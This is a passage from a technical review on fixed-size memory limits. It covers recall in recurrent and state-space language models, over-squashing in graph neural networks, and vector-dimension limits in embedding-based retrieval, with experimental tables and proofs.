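A tester who matched the number of weights by adding layers would have concluded that Mamba can't copy. The table is also evidence against a simple version of the capacity explanation. Each Mamba layer has its own state, whose size is proportional to the width, so doubling the layers doubled the total state, while widening them increased it by only 38%. Yet the wider network did far better. A limit within each layer could still explain this, as could the difficulty of training deeper recurrent networks.

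With a single layer, the ranking reversed. Mamba scored 99% on multi-query recall and attention 2%, however wide the attention layer was. Attention needs one layer to link each value to the key before it and a second to look up the key. Adding a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those just before it, raised single-layer attention's score to 99%.

Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that Transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train rather than in what they can express. This conclusion holds at most for the loads they tested (up to 64 pairs), because a fixed-size state can store only a limited number of bits, whatever the learning rate.

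### Similar scores from different mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used a form of activation patching to find out how networks recall. They trained two-layer networks on lists of 32 pairs followed by one query. They then replaced the relevant key in the list with another token, which made the answer impossible to find, and restored the original activity at one position in the input to the second layer.

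If restoring the value's position brings back the answer, the first layer has stored the key together with the value, and the second layer can look it up. This two-step method is called induction. If restoring the query's position brings back the answer, the first layer has already fetched it.

| Network (width 256) | Probability of the right answer | Position that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | value |
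| Based (short convolutions and linear attention) | 98.5% | value |
| Mamba | 90.3% | query |
| DeltaNet (linear attention with a correcting update) | 84.8% | query |
| Hyena | 29.9% | query |

Mamba has its own version of induction inside a single layer. Each layer contains a short convolution as well as the recurrent state. In nine of the ten networks that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key to the position of the next key, so the state only had to retrieve the answer. Mamba failed the task when the team removed the convolution.

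This contradicts Okpekpe and Orvieto, whose single-layer Mamba scored 98% without its convolution. Differences in training may explain the conflict, though nobody has tested this. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained their networks for 50 passes through the data, with several queries per sequence. Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained theirs for 16 passes with one query per sequence, which gave the networks far fewer answers to learn from.

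The convolution's importance also depends on the test items. Standard recall tests put each value directly after its key, where a short convolution can connect them. Arora, Rathi and colleagues built a second task, Associative Treecall, from an artificial grammar in which related tokens can be far apart. Mamba still learned this task without the convolution, using two-layer induction to reach 93.4%. An ablation on the standard task alone would have made the convolution look essential to recall in general.

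*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found a two-stage mechanism in both Transformers and state-space models trained on ordinary text. One part of the network summarises a segment, such as an answer option, in a single token, and a later part retrieves the relevant summary. The state-space models' patterns were smoother and less focused than the Transformers'.

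### Comparing models with equal states

Mamba, DeltaNet and similar models differ in several components, so comparing whole models cannot show which component affects recall. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) gave small one-layer networks the same state size, 1,024 numbers, and changed one component at a time. The table shows average accuracy on lists of 32 pairs.

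| State update | Without short convolution | With short convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3% | 99.2% |
| RWKV-7 without its step for removing old values | 39.0% | 95.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |

The convolution improved recall more than any other component, even though it does not enlarge the state. Without it, accuracy declined gradually as the lists grew from 8 to 32 pairs, which Boesch and Wee describe as the mark of a capacity limit. Adding the convolution let the same state hold all 32 pairs almost perfectly, so a gradual decline is weak evidence that a state is full.

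Tuning also changed these figures. With a better learning rate, Gated DeltaNet without the convolution rose to 87.0%, reducing the convolution's advantage from 47 points to 13. Mamba-2 without the convolution never exceeded 17.2%. Boesch and Wee used a simplified Mamba-2, and the official version reached 95.5% with tuning. When they made the networks four times as wide, with 16 times the state, every design solved every list, so these differences appear only when the state is small.

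They also warned about small samples. In the first three training runs, a component that gradually fades old memories seemed to lower accuracy by 32 points. Over 20 runs, the difference was 4 points, well within what chance could produce. Their discussion still lists fading as a drawback, though their larger sample contradicts this.

A second test seemed to show a much stricter limit. The networks, now with two layers, read only four pairs, then a stretch of distracting tokens, then a query. Every recurrent network scored about 2% (chance) at all three lengths from 64 to 256 tokens, while attention scored 100%. Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, because a 64-token sequence has room for at most 32 pairs, so even a network that stored everything would have held no more than in the first test. Gradual forgetting would have made longer sequences harder, but the scores were equally low at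 every length.

Boesch and Wee proposed that the networks had not learned to ignore the distractors, because a single answer at the end of a long sequence provides little training signal. They kept the architecture the same and varied the distance between pairs and query during training, from zero to the full length. Accuracy at the full distance rose from 2.1% to 100% in the best runs, and 7 of 10 runs exceeded 80%. Asking more questions per sequence without varying the distance succeeded in 1 run of 10.

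On longer sequences, the network again failed under some training schedules but succeeded under others. At 256 tokens, random distances failed in all nine runs, but gradually increasing the distances worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, increasing them on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, but increasing them only while the network's accuracy stayed above 60% worked in all six. Researchers who had stopped at any of these failures could have mistaken a limit of the training schedule for a limit of the architecture.

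The curriculum may not teach general recall. Boesch and Wee report that it also worked in language models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, but those models performed at chance on tokens that the recall training had not used.

### What remains of the capacity explanation

The limit in bits applies to every fixed-state model, however it is trained. Brösamle tested small networks on lists of up to 4,096 key-value pairs. Gated DeltaNet's accuracy fell once the lists became long enough, while Transformers continued to recall the values. Both were trained on gradually longer lists, and even the Transformers failed to learn the task when training began with longer lists. A third design, which uses a store that grows with the text, looks up only the most recent key that matches exactly. After training on lists of 8 pairs, it recalled values almost perfectly from lists of 4,096.

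A capacity limit would produce this pattern, but Boesch and Wee's result with the convolution shows that a falling curve alone does not show that capacity is the cause. A stronger test would enlarge the state, keep the rest of the network the same and tune each version separately. If capacity is the cause, the number of pairs a network can recall should grow with the size of the state.

So limited capacity remains a good explanation for failures with very many pairs, but a poor one for failures with a few pairs among distractors, unless the network also fails to learn what to leave out of its state.

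### Synthetic tasks in architecture design

Comparing two designs by training large models is expensive, so researchers often compare small models on synthetic tasks first. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) argues that plain recall is too shallow for this purpose, because small networks with few layers can solve it. In one of the paper's five tasks, the network must instead find the k-th successor of an item, which requires chaining several recalls without writing out the steps.

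These tasks led to Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of its own and the three preceding vectors:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position t, the w's are learned weights, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. With Canon layers, a simple form of linear attention could chain four steps instead of one. Removing Mamba-2's built-in convolution lowered the number of steps it could chain to the level of that simple form, which agrees with other evidence that much of Mamba's performance comes from the convolution. Even with Canon layers, Transformers could chain two to four times as many steps as recurrent models. The recurrent states were far larger than the tasks required, so Allen-Zhu attributes this gap to errors that build up in compression and retrieval.

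Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, checked the predictions in 64 training runs, using models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights and at least a trillion tokens each, and several held. Canon layers improved Transformers in every matched comparison and saved about 30% of the training tokens at the largest size. They also raised simple linear attention to within 0.3 points of the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet on standard benchmarks. Earlier runs with 1.3-billion-weight models and 100 billion tokens had shown almost none of these differences. The results of synthetic tasks on networks with under 100 million weights therefore predicted the outcome better than ordinary training at medium scale did.

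The recall deficit also persisted. Recurrent models matched or beat Transformers on the average of 13 standard benchmarks, which mostly test stored knowledge. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five sentences stating people's birth years, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one of the years. Guessing among the five would score 20%. The largest models scored as follows.

| Unrelated tokens | Recurrent models | Transformers |
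|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | 94.9–98.2% | at least 99.5% |
| 2,000 | 68.2% at best | above 97% |
| 4,000 | 50.2% at best | 94.6% with Canon layers |

With 4,000 unrelated tokens, the input could slightly exceed the length used in training, so the row for 2,000 is the cleaner comparison. A popular test that hides one odd sentence about a "magic number" in a text largely failed to reveal the deficit. With 500 tokens of background, all the models scored at least 99.4%, probably because such a sentence stands out.

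Allen-Zhu rules out capacity as the cause because the state is much larger than five facts require. The state has enough bits even for the whole text. A text of 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 needs at most 34,000 bits, and the state in one block of the largest models has about a million numbers. But the state is split into 32 separate matrices, and each can return at most 128 arbitrary values exactly. If every token writes to every matrix, 2,000 tokens will interfere with one another long before the state runs out of bits. To avoid this, the models would have to learn to write selectively, as in Boesch and Wee's experiment. Allen-Zhu likewise concludes that recurrent models learn this skill slowly, and does not rule out that longer training or better data would close the gap.

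Some synthetic results remain untested at full scale. The prediction that Transformers chain recalls better is still unchecked because almost every model was near chance on two-step questions. Success on a synthetic task may also not carry over to language models. Brösamle's lookup design was nearly perfect on 4,096 synthetic pairs, but in language models with up to 834 million weights it recalled rare phrases less well than ordinary attention. It still used distant repetitions better than Gated DeltaNet did. Training a smaller version on five times as much text improved its average loss but worsened its recall at every distance.

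### Hybrid models

Many developers now combine attention and recurrent layers. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what each contributes in two such hybrids, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. After each model read a text, they deleted either its attention store or its recurrent state and then had it answer. With only the attention store, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy on exact recall. With only the recurrent state, they recalled nothing but usually still answered in the right language. When the team combined the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another, the answer's content came from the first text and its language from the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a similar division in Qwen3.5, where removing attention harmed recall more and removing the recurrent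 layers harmed general text prediction more.

These experiments show what the recurrent layers do in a model that also has attention, but not what they could have learned alone, since training puts little pressure on them to store facts that attention can already look up. The recurrent state may also hold more than the deletion test suggests. *The Key Handoff* (2026) took four hybrids and replaced the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with memory built from a different fact. The new fact's answer became more likely in all four models, so these layers can retrieve some facts from their own memory.

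## Compressed messages in graph neural networks

The load on a recurrent language model's fixed-size state grows steadily as it reads. In a graph neural network, the load on a vector can double with every step. The input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each node has a vector of fixed size, and each layer updates it using the vectors of the node's neighbours:

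$$h_v^{(k)} = f_k\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, \{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}_v\}\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node v after k rounds, $\mathcal{N}_v$ is the set of its neighbours, and $f_k$ is a learned function. This process is called message passing. Information from a node r steps away takes r rounds to arrive. If every node receives messages from two new nodes, ten rounds combine information from 1,024 nodes in a vector whose size has not changed.

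Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, named this problem over-squashing and proposed it as the reason graph networks do badly on tasks that depend on distant nodes. The usual explanation for poor performance in deep graph networks had been over-smoothing, in which the nodes' vectors become more alike with every round until the network can't tell them apart.

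### The Tree-NeighborsMatch test

To test their explanation, Alon and Yahav built graphs shaped like binary trees of depth r. Each of the $2^r$ leaves has its own letter and number. The root has only a number, and the network must output the letter of the leaf with the same number. In a tree of depth 2, the leaves might be A3, B1, C4 and D2. If the root's number is 4, the answer is C.

Messages travel only towards the root, and the pairing of letters and numbers changes from tree to tree. The nodes below the root don't receive its number, so they can't pick out the pair that matters and must pass on all of them. Each extra level doubles the number of pairs that have to reach the root, so depth determines how severe the over-squashing is. In the original description, the numbers are counts of blue neighbours, but Alon and Yahav gave the network each count directly so that poor counting could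 not cause a failure.

They measured accuracy on the training examples. A network that gets these right but new examples wrong has failed to generalise, while one that still gets the training examples wrong after tens of thousands of passes has a problem of expressivity or learnability.

| Network | How a node combines its neighbours' vectors | Largest depth with 100% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
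| GCN | sum with fixed weights | 3 |
| GIN | plain sum | 3 |
| GAT | attention | 4 |
| GGNN | gated recurrent update | 4 |

At depth 4, GCN got 70% of the training examples right, where guessing would give about 6%. No network reached 100% at depth 5.

The difference between the architectures fits the explanation. GCN and GIN merge the two branches below the root before combining them with the root's own vector. GAT can use the root's number to ignore the wrong branch, so each vector needs to hold information from only half of the leaves, which should let GAT handle trees exactly one level deeper. Alon and Yahav suspect that GGNN's gates do something similar.

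Alon and Yahav ran a control experiment to test whether distance alone caused the failures. They kept the tree at depth 2, with four leaves, and inserted a chain of nodes between the tree and the target, so that the leaves were four to eight steps from the target. All the networks reached close to 100% accuracy.

### What a node vector can hold

Alon and Yahav also derived a limit by counting cases, like the limit on a recurrent state. There are $(2^r)!$ ways to assign the letters to the leaves, and they divide this by $2^{2^r-1}$ on the grounds that the order of two sibling nodes doesn't matter. With a vector of d numbers of 32 bits each, a network can solve every tree only if

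$$2^{32d} > \frac{(2^r)!}{2^{2^r-1}}$$

For the 32 numbers in their experiment, this gives a maximum depth of 7. The division makes the bound slightly too lenient, because swapping the letters of two siblings changes the right answer for both of their numbers. However, the maximum is also 7 without the division.

The failures began well before that limit. Telling apart the 16! assignments at depth 4 takes 44 bits, and the vector has 1,024. A network could in principle fit the training data with even fewer bits by memorising the examples, since there were never more than 32,000 and 15 bits can tell that many apart. Widening the vector also helped less than the bit counts would suggest. With 512 numbers, networks fitted depth 7 at most, although the vector had about 23 times the bits required at that depth.

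Alon and Yahav acknowledge that training can fail to find a solution that exists. Their count therefore suggests that these failures are a problem of learnability, as with the fixed-length vector in translation. They tried several activation functions, normalisation methods and batch sizes, but they don't list the learning rate among the things they varied, and varying it changed the conclusions about recall in recurrent models.

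### Two difficulties in one test

Abboud, Dimitrov and Ceylan (2022), in *Shortest Path Networks for Graph Property Prediction*, objected that increasing the depth in Tree-NeighborsMatch both sends more information through each vector and exponentially increases the number of leaves with rival answers, from 16 at depth 4 to 32 at depth 5. A network might fail because the messages are too compressed or because it can't pick the right leaf from so many. The chain experiment doesn't separate these explanations because it kept both the amount of information and the number of rival answers small.

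Their replacement, h-Proximity, always has two possible answers. The network must decide whether every red node has at most two blue nodes within h steps. The graphs have 15 to 25 levels of 3 to 10 nodes each, and every node has an edge to every node in the next level. The number of nodes within h steps therefore grows only in proportion to h, while the number of routes messages can take grows exponentially. The graphs come in pairs that differ by a single edge, which brings a third blue node within range of a red one. Both graphs in a pair have the same colours, so the network can't find the answer by counting colours alone.

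Abboud and colleagues compared ordinary message passing with two designs that let distant nodes communicate directly. In their shortest path network, each node receives separate messages from the nodes at each distance up to five steps. Graphormer uses attention between all pairs of nodes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Network | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 5 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 65.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
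| GAT | 91.7% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Shortest path network limited to direct neighbours (equivalent to GIN) | 99.4% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Shortest path network, up to five steps | 96.9% | 95.5% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Graphormer | 94.1% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 96.8% |

Ordinary message passing still fails when there are no rival answers, so the number of rival answers can't be the only reason it has trouble with distant nodes. But h-Proximity adds a separate difficulty, because the same message can arrive more than once. With ten nodes per level, a blue node two levels away sends its message to the red node by ten routes, and the network must count it only once. This duplication could make a network fail even if its vectors have ample capacity.

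The high scores are also open to doubt. Every graph with the answer "no" has one more edge than the regular pattern, so a network could detect the irregularity and ignore the colours. Testing the networks on graphs without colours would show how much they rely on this shortcut. The shortcut doesn't explain the low scores, since the ordinary networks failed even though it was available.

### Width, depth and the shape of the graph

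Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, approached the problem through sensitivity, which is how much a node's final vector changes when the input at a distant node changes. For a network with m layers, they proved that

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_v^{(m)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} \right\| \le (c\,w\,p)^m \, (S^m)_{vu}$$

The first factor depends on the network, where c is the steepest slope of its activation function, w is its largest weight and p is the width of its vectors. The second factor depends on the graph and adds up all m-step routes from u to v, each weighted by the share of the message that survives at every step.

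Di Giovanni and colleagues tested the bound by having networks copy one label from one node to another at distance r. They used a ring, a ring with extra crossing edges, and a tightly connected cluster of nodes with a path attached. At distance 10, the graph factor for GCN is about 0.026 for the crossed ring, 0.002 for the plain ring and 0.00014 for the cluster with a path. The networks' accuracy followed the same order, so distance alone does not determine the difficulty. They conclude that the shape of the graph matters most, and they measure it by commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one node to the other and back.

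Wider vectors make a GCN more sensitive to every node, which lets it copy the label over longer distances but risks overfitting. Narrower vectors already have room for the label, since there is only one to copy, so an improvement from widening a vector is weak evidence that the vector was full.

Adding layers generally doesn't help. The sensitivity shrinks exponentially with distance when the network has about as many layers as there are steps between the nodes. In much deeper networks, the training signal can fade before it reaches the early layers, a problem known as vanishing gradients. If each layer passes on at most 90% of the signal, at most about 0.5% is left after 50 layers. Very deep networks may therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with compression.

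### Full vectors and fading signals

By this point, researchers were using "over-squashing" to mean two different faults. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, argue that the term confuses the merging of too many messages in one vector with a shortage of edges between parts of a graph. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *gLSTM*, draw a different distinction, between a vector that can't store enough and a signal that fades on the way. They found that Tree-NeighborsMatch combines these two problems. In GCN, as the number of leaves increased, a leaf's influence on the root fell much faster in deep trees than in flat ones, where every leaf is next to the root.

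To test storage separately, they adapted associative recall to a graph with only two rounds of messages. A central node receives key-value pairs from N neighbours in the first round and the query in the second. Even the largest GCN began to fail at N = 8. Above N = 16, GCN's sensitivity rose again but its accuracy didn't improve, so a fading signal doesn't explain the failure. The team's own network, gLSTM, stores the pairs in a matrix, much like linear attention, and recalled them perfectly until N reached the size of the matrix.

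Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Range Oversquashing*, reached a similar conclusion with a task in which n labels must pass through one central node to n targets. As n grew, GCN's accuracy fell while its gradients shrank only slightly. When GCN had to copy a single label around a ring, accuracy and gradients both collapsed. Some common repairs fail on the first task. Adding central nodes, for example, doesn't help because they all receive the same messages and compute the same vector. A Transformer, which lets every target look up its source directly, scored 100% at every size.

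The team also proved a minimum size for the central vector, which for 200 labels is only 21 numbers of 32 bits each. Although the tests were designed to isolate storage, most of the message-passing networks did poorly even with 1,024 numbers, far more than the minimum. GAT reached 90%, but only with a very low learning rate and long training. Mishayev and colleagues believe the main difficulty is learning to turn a large set of inputs into one vector without distorting them.

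### Over-squashing on real tasks

To look for over-squashing in real data, Alon and Yahav took networks that other researchers had tuned and connected every node to every other in the last layer. On QM9, a set of about 130,000 small molecules, this reduced the error in predicting chemical properties by 42% on average. Longer reach alone doesn't explain the improvement, since most of the networks already had enough layers to span at least 90% of the molecules, and versions with ten layers did no better.

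Limited space in the vectors is also an unlikely explanation. Doubling the width of one network's vectors from 128 to 256 numbers reduced its error by only 5.5%. Listing all the atoms and bonds in a typical QM9 molecule takes roughly 200 bits, and 128 numbers hold 4,096 bits. The extra connections also give the training signal a shorter path, as attention does in translation.

Some of the improvement probably came from weaknesses in the original networks. Abboud and colleagues built a simpler network with ordinary message passing whose errors on QM9 were about 15% lower than those of the best original networks they compared. On ENZYMES, a set of 600 proteins, the fully connected layer had raised GIN's accuracy from 59.6% to 67.7%. Abboud and colleagues added a lower learning rate to the settings they tried and reached 67.5% with a network equivalent to GIN, without the extra connections,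 so poor optimisation could account for the whole effect on that dataset.

In January 2026, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer argued in *Position* that over-squashing matters little on the tasks researchers commonly use. They tested three methods that rewire the graph. EGP sends every second round of messages through a well-connected artificial graph, while BORF and SDRF add edges at bottlenecks and remove some elsewhere. The table shows each method's best result at any depth from 2 to 64 layers, measured by accuracy or, for Peptides-func, average precision.

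| Dataset | Original graph | EGP | BORF | SDRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1% | 77.7% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Photo | 86.0% | 77.9% | 82.0% | 85.8% |
| ENZYMES | 60.6% | 50.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% |
| PROTEINS | 66.5% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Peptides-func | 60.7% | 42.9% | 59.7% | 56.7% |

Rewiring helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Across ten datasets, a measure of bottleneck severity did not consistently predict accuracy. Kormann and colleagues suggest that the information needed for most labels lies within a few steps, and that a network can often process parts of it separately without holding everything in one vector.

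This is good evidence against rewiring as a general remedy, but weaker evidence that over-squashing is harmless. Cora is a citation network, and Alon and Yahav excluded such networks from their claim because the labels depend mostly on close neighbours. Rewiring also mainly addresses fading signals and poor connections. It may do nothing for a vector that has to combine too many messages, as the experiment with extra central nodes showed. On Peptides-func, a dataset designed to require distant information, gLSTM scored 72.5% and a well-tuned GCN 68.6%, though the two models differ in more than memory.

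Kormann and colleagues want researchers to measure where the relevant information lies in each dataset before they blame over-squashing. Its location can differ even within one dataset. On QM9, letting Abboud and colleagues' network receive messages directly from nodes up to ten steps away reduced its errors by 84% for four measures of a molecule's energy, but by only 11% for the first five properties listed.

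## Limits set by vector dimension: document retrieval and next-word prediction

Many search systems fit a whole document into one vector, much as a graph network fits messages from many nodes into one vector. An encoder turns each document into a vector of d numbers, where d is often between 768 and 4,096, and the system stores these vectors in an index. A query also becomes a vector of d numbers, and the system returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest inner product with it. This method, called single-vector retrieval, is fast because the document vectors don't depend on the query, so the system computes them only once. Testers usually measure recall@k, the share of relevant documents that appear among the first k results.

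### Sets of results that no query can return

Most systems scale every vector to length 1. In two dimensions, the vectors then lie on a circle, and the two documents closest to any query are neighbours on that circle. If four documents lie in the order A, B, C, D, a query can return AB, BC, CD or DA as its top two, but never AC or BD. Better training can move the documents around the circle, but two of the six pairs will always be missing.

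Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to any number of dimensions in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Their first argument uses a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, containing +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which scaling and adding can produce all the others. The sign rank of the relevance table is the lowest rank of any table of numbers whose signs match its entries. The system's scores form a table of the same shape, whose rank is at most d, the number of dimensions in the vectors. If the sign rank is r, the vectors need at least r − 1 dimensions to put every relevant document ahead of every irrelevant one for each query, and r dimensions are enough.

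The current version of the paper relies on a different theorem, which requires a margin: each relevant document must outscore each irrelevant one by at least 2γ. If some query must be able to retrieve every possible set of k documents out of n, then

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

For any two different sets of k documents, some document i is only in the first and some document j is only in the second. The first set's query must score i above j by 2γ, and the second set's query must score j above i by 2γ. The two query vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit on a d-dimensional sphere.

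With γ = 0.1, retrieving every possible pair of documents from a collection of a million requires vectors with at least 12 dimensions, and retrieving every possible set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. The second figure is close to the 4,096 dimensions of the largest vectors used in research.

### The LIMIT test set

Weller and colleagues built a test set, LIMIT, to show the effect in plain language. Each of its 50,000 documents lists the things one person likes, such as quokkas and apples. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two people do. The correct answers all come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each query a different pair. A small version of the test set contains only those 46 documents.

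| System | Recall@2, 50,000 documents | Recall@100, 50,000 documents | Recall@2, 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embed | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The first three are single-vector systems. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector system, which keeps a vector for every token and compares each query token with its best match in the document. BM25 is a much older method that counts the words a query and a document share, giving rare words more weight. The items themselves are easy. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when its prompt contained the 46 documents.

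Weller and colleagues argue that dimension is the limiting factor, partly because scores rose with it. On the small version, Promptriever's recall@2 was 6.1% with the first 32 numbers of each vector and 54.3% with all 4,096. But shortening a finished vector also deletes whatever the encoder stored in the rest of it. Qwen3 also has 4,096 dimensions but scored only 19.0%, no better than with 2,048.

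For all pairs of 46 documents and γ = 0.1, the theorem requires only three dimensions. Weller and colleagues point out that this is a loose lower bound and estimated a more realistic figure by leaving out the encoders and the text. They adjusted the query and document vectors directly until they gave the right answers, then added documents until this no longer worked. Twelve dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents. They acknowledge that the models' failures on the small version therefore also suggest weaknesses other than vector dimension.

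Weller and colleagues tested whether the models failed only because long lists of likes were unfamiliar. They trained an encoder on similar queries about other things, a test much like inoculation by fine-tuning, and repeated this with vectors of 32 to 1,024 numbers. Recall@10 never exceeded 2.8%, so they concluded that unfamiliar data was not the problem. Training on the test queries themselves raised recall@10 to at least 98.4% at every vector size.

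These results also count against dimension as the root cause. If dimension were the root cause, widening the vectors from 32 to 1,024 numbers should have removed most of the failures, but it raised recall@10 only from 0% to 2.8%. And when the encoder was trained on the answers, it reproduced nearly all of them with 32-number vectors.

### Five dimensions are enough in principle

S. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) replied in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough when each query has at most k relevant documents, however many documents there are. LIMIT has k = 2, so five dimensions are enough.

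The proof uses polynomials. Number the documents in any order and give document j the vector $(1, j, j^2, j^3, j^4)$. Its inner product with a query vector $(a_0, a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4)$ is the value at j of the polynomial with those coefficients. Each query therefore needs a polynomial that is positive at its relevant documents and negative at all the others. If documents 3 and 7 are relevant, this one works:

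$$-(x-2.5)(x-3.5)(x-6.5)(x-7.5)$$

The polynomial is about 3.9 at documents 3 and 7 and negative at all other whole numbers. Each relevant document adds at most two sign changes, so k relevant documents need a polynomial of degree at most 2k, which has at most 2k + 1 coefficients.

This answers the sign-rank argument but not the theorem with a margin. The last entry in document 46's vector is nearly 4.5 million, and scaling such vectors to length 1 makes many of them almost identical. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the margin that this construction guarantees. For 46 documents, that margin is about one hundred-millionth, so a slight change to a document or a rounding error could change the results.

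Bangachev and colleagues also calculated how many dimensions a useful margin requires. With unlimited dimensions, the largest possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. Reaching a margin of that order takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(n/k)$. With ten relevant documents per query ($k = 10$), increasing the number of documents $n$ from a million to a billion raises the required dimension by only about 60%. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, likewise prove that without a required margin, the minimum dimension depends on $k$ and not on $n$. Dimension is therefore a serious constraint mainly for queries with hundreds or thousands of relevant documents, which LIMIT doesn't contain.

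In the experiment without encoders, Weller and colleagues fitted a curve to their results for 4 to 45 dimensions and extrapolated it to estimate that 4,096 dimensions could handle all pairs among 250 million documents. They trained the vectors with the InfoNCE loss, which compares a relevant document's score with the scores of all the documents for that query. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which judges each query-document pair separately, and succeeded with close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The curve therefore measures what training with InfoNCE can find, and other methods can find solutions in far fewer dimensions.

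### Unfamiliar data and crowded results

To look for other causes of the failures, S and colleagues first replaced the things people like with unrelated single-token nouns, so that models could no longer confuse "iced tea" with "black tea". The single-vector model's recall@10 rose only from 1.2% to 3.1%, while the multi-vector model's recall@2 rose from 27.4% to 96.8%. The original wording had therefore caused most of the multi-vector model's errors but few of the single-vector model's errors.

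They then fine-tuned the single-vector model on 848 similar queries, which raised its recall@10 from 1.2% to 39.7%. They concluded that unfamiliar data was a major cause, contrary to Weller and colleagues.

However, much of that gain may come from the model learning to rank the 46 core documents first for every query. That would explain why recall@50 was exactly 100% after fine-tuning. Ranking those 46 in random order would by itself give a recall@10 of 21.7%. In a second experiment, S and colleagues split the original 1,000 queries into 800 for training and 200 for testing, so the training answers all came from the core. Recall@2 was 4.8% and recall@10 was 18.0%, about what random ranking within the core would give, so the model had learned which documents tend to be answers but apparently not who likes what.

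The first experiment's score of 39.7% is well above 21.7%, so that model learned some matching. But a model fine-tuned on LIMIT found none of the answers in the version with single-token nouns, where it had found a few before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also harmed ordinary search. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, recall@100 fell from 63.1% to 38.1% for the single-vector model, but only from 83.0% to 82.0% for the multi-vector model.

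Another proposed cause is drowning. As a collection grows, so does the chance that some irrelevant document will outscore a relevant one. S and colleagues measure the protection against this as the distance between the average relevant and irrelevant scores, in standard deviations of the irrelevant scores:

$$G = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma_-} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

The approximation comes from a simple model in which each item is a random direction, a document's vector is the scaled sum of its ℓ items, and a query names one item. Longer lists reduce G because every item adds noise to the others. In a similar model of multi-vector retrieval, G falls only with the square root of log ℓ. In a preliminary test on real data, S and colleagues added a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact, a small collection of scientific abstracts, and the single-vector model's recall@10 fell by about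 20%.

The two versions of LIMIT show how much drowning matters. Cutting the collection from 50,000 documents to 46 raises Qwen3's recall@2 from 0.8% to 19.0% and Promptriever's from 3.0% to 54.3%. Drowning is therefore part of the problem, but Qwen3 still misses 81% of the relevant documents in the smaller collection. The simple model can't explain these misses, because with 4,096 dimensions and LIMIT's 48 items per document, G would be about 9 and chance would almost never rank an irrelevant document above a relevant one. Real encoders must therefore arrange the items far less efficiently than random directions would.

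### Computing the best possible recall

The experiments above don't show whether a particular encoder's document vectors make it possible to retrieve the right documents. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating the best recall that any query vectors could achieve with a given index. The calculation uses a ranking support vector machine (ranking SVM), an older method for learning to order items.

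1. Encode all the documents and keep their vectors $v$ fixed.
2. Take one query, ignore its text, and treat its vector x as unknown.
3. For each relevant document p and each irrelevant document n, require x to score p above n. In LIMIT, this gives nearly 100,000 requirements per query.
4. Search for the x that best meets these requirements by solving

$$\min_{x,\ \xi \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{p,n} \xi_{p,n} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle x, v_p - v_n \rangle \ge 1 - \xi_{p,n}$$

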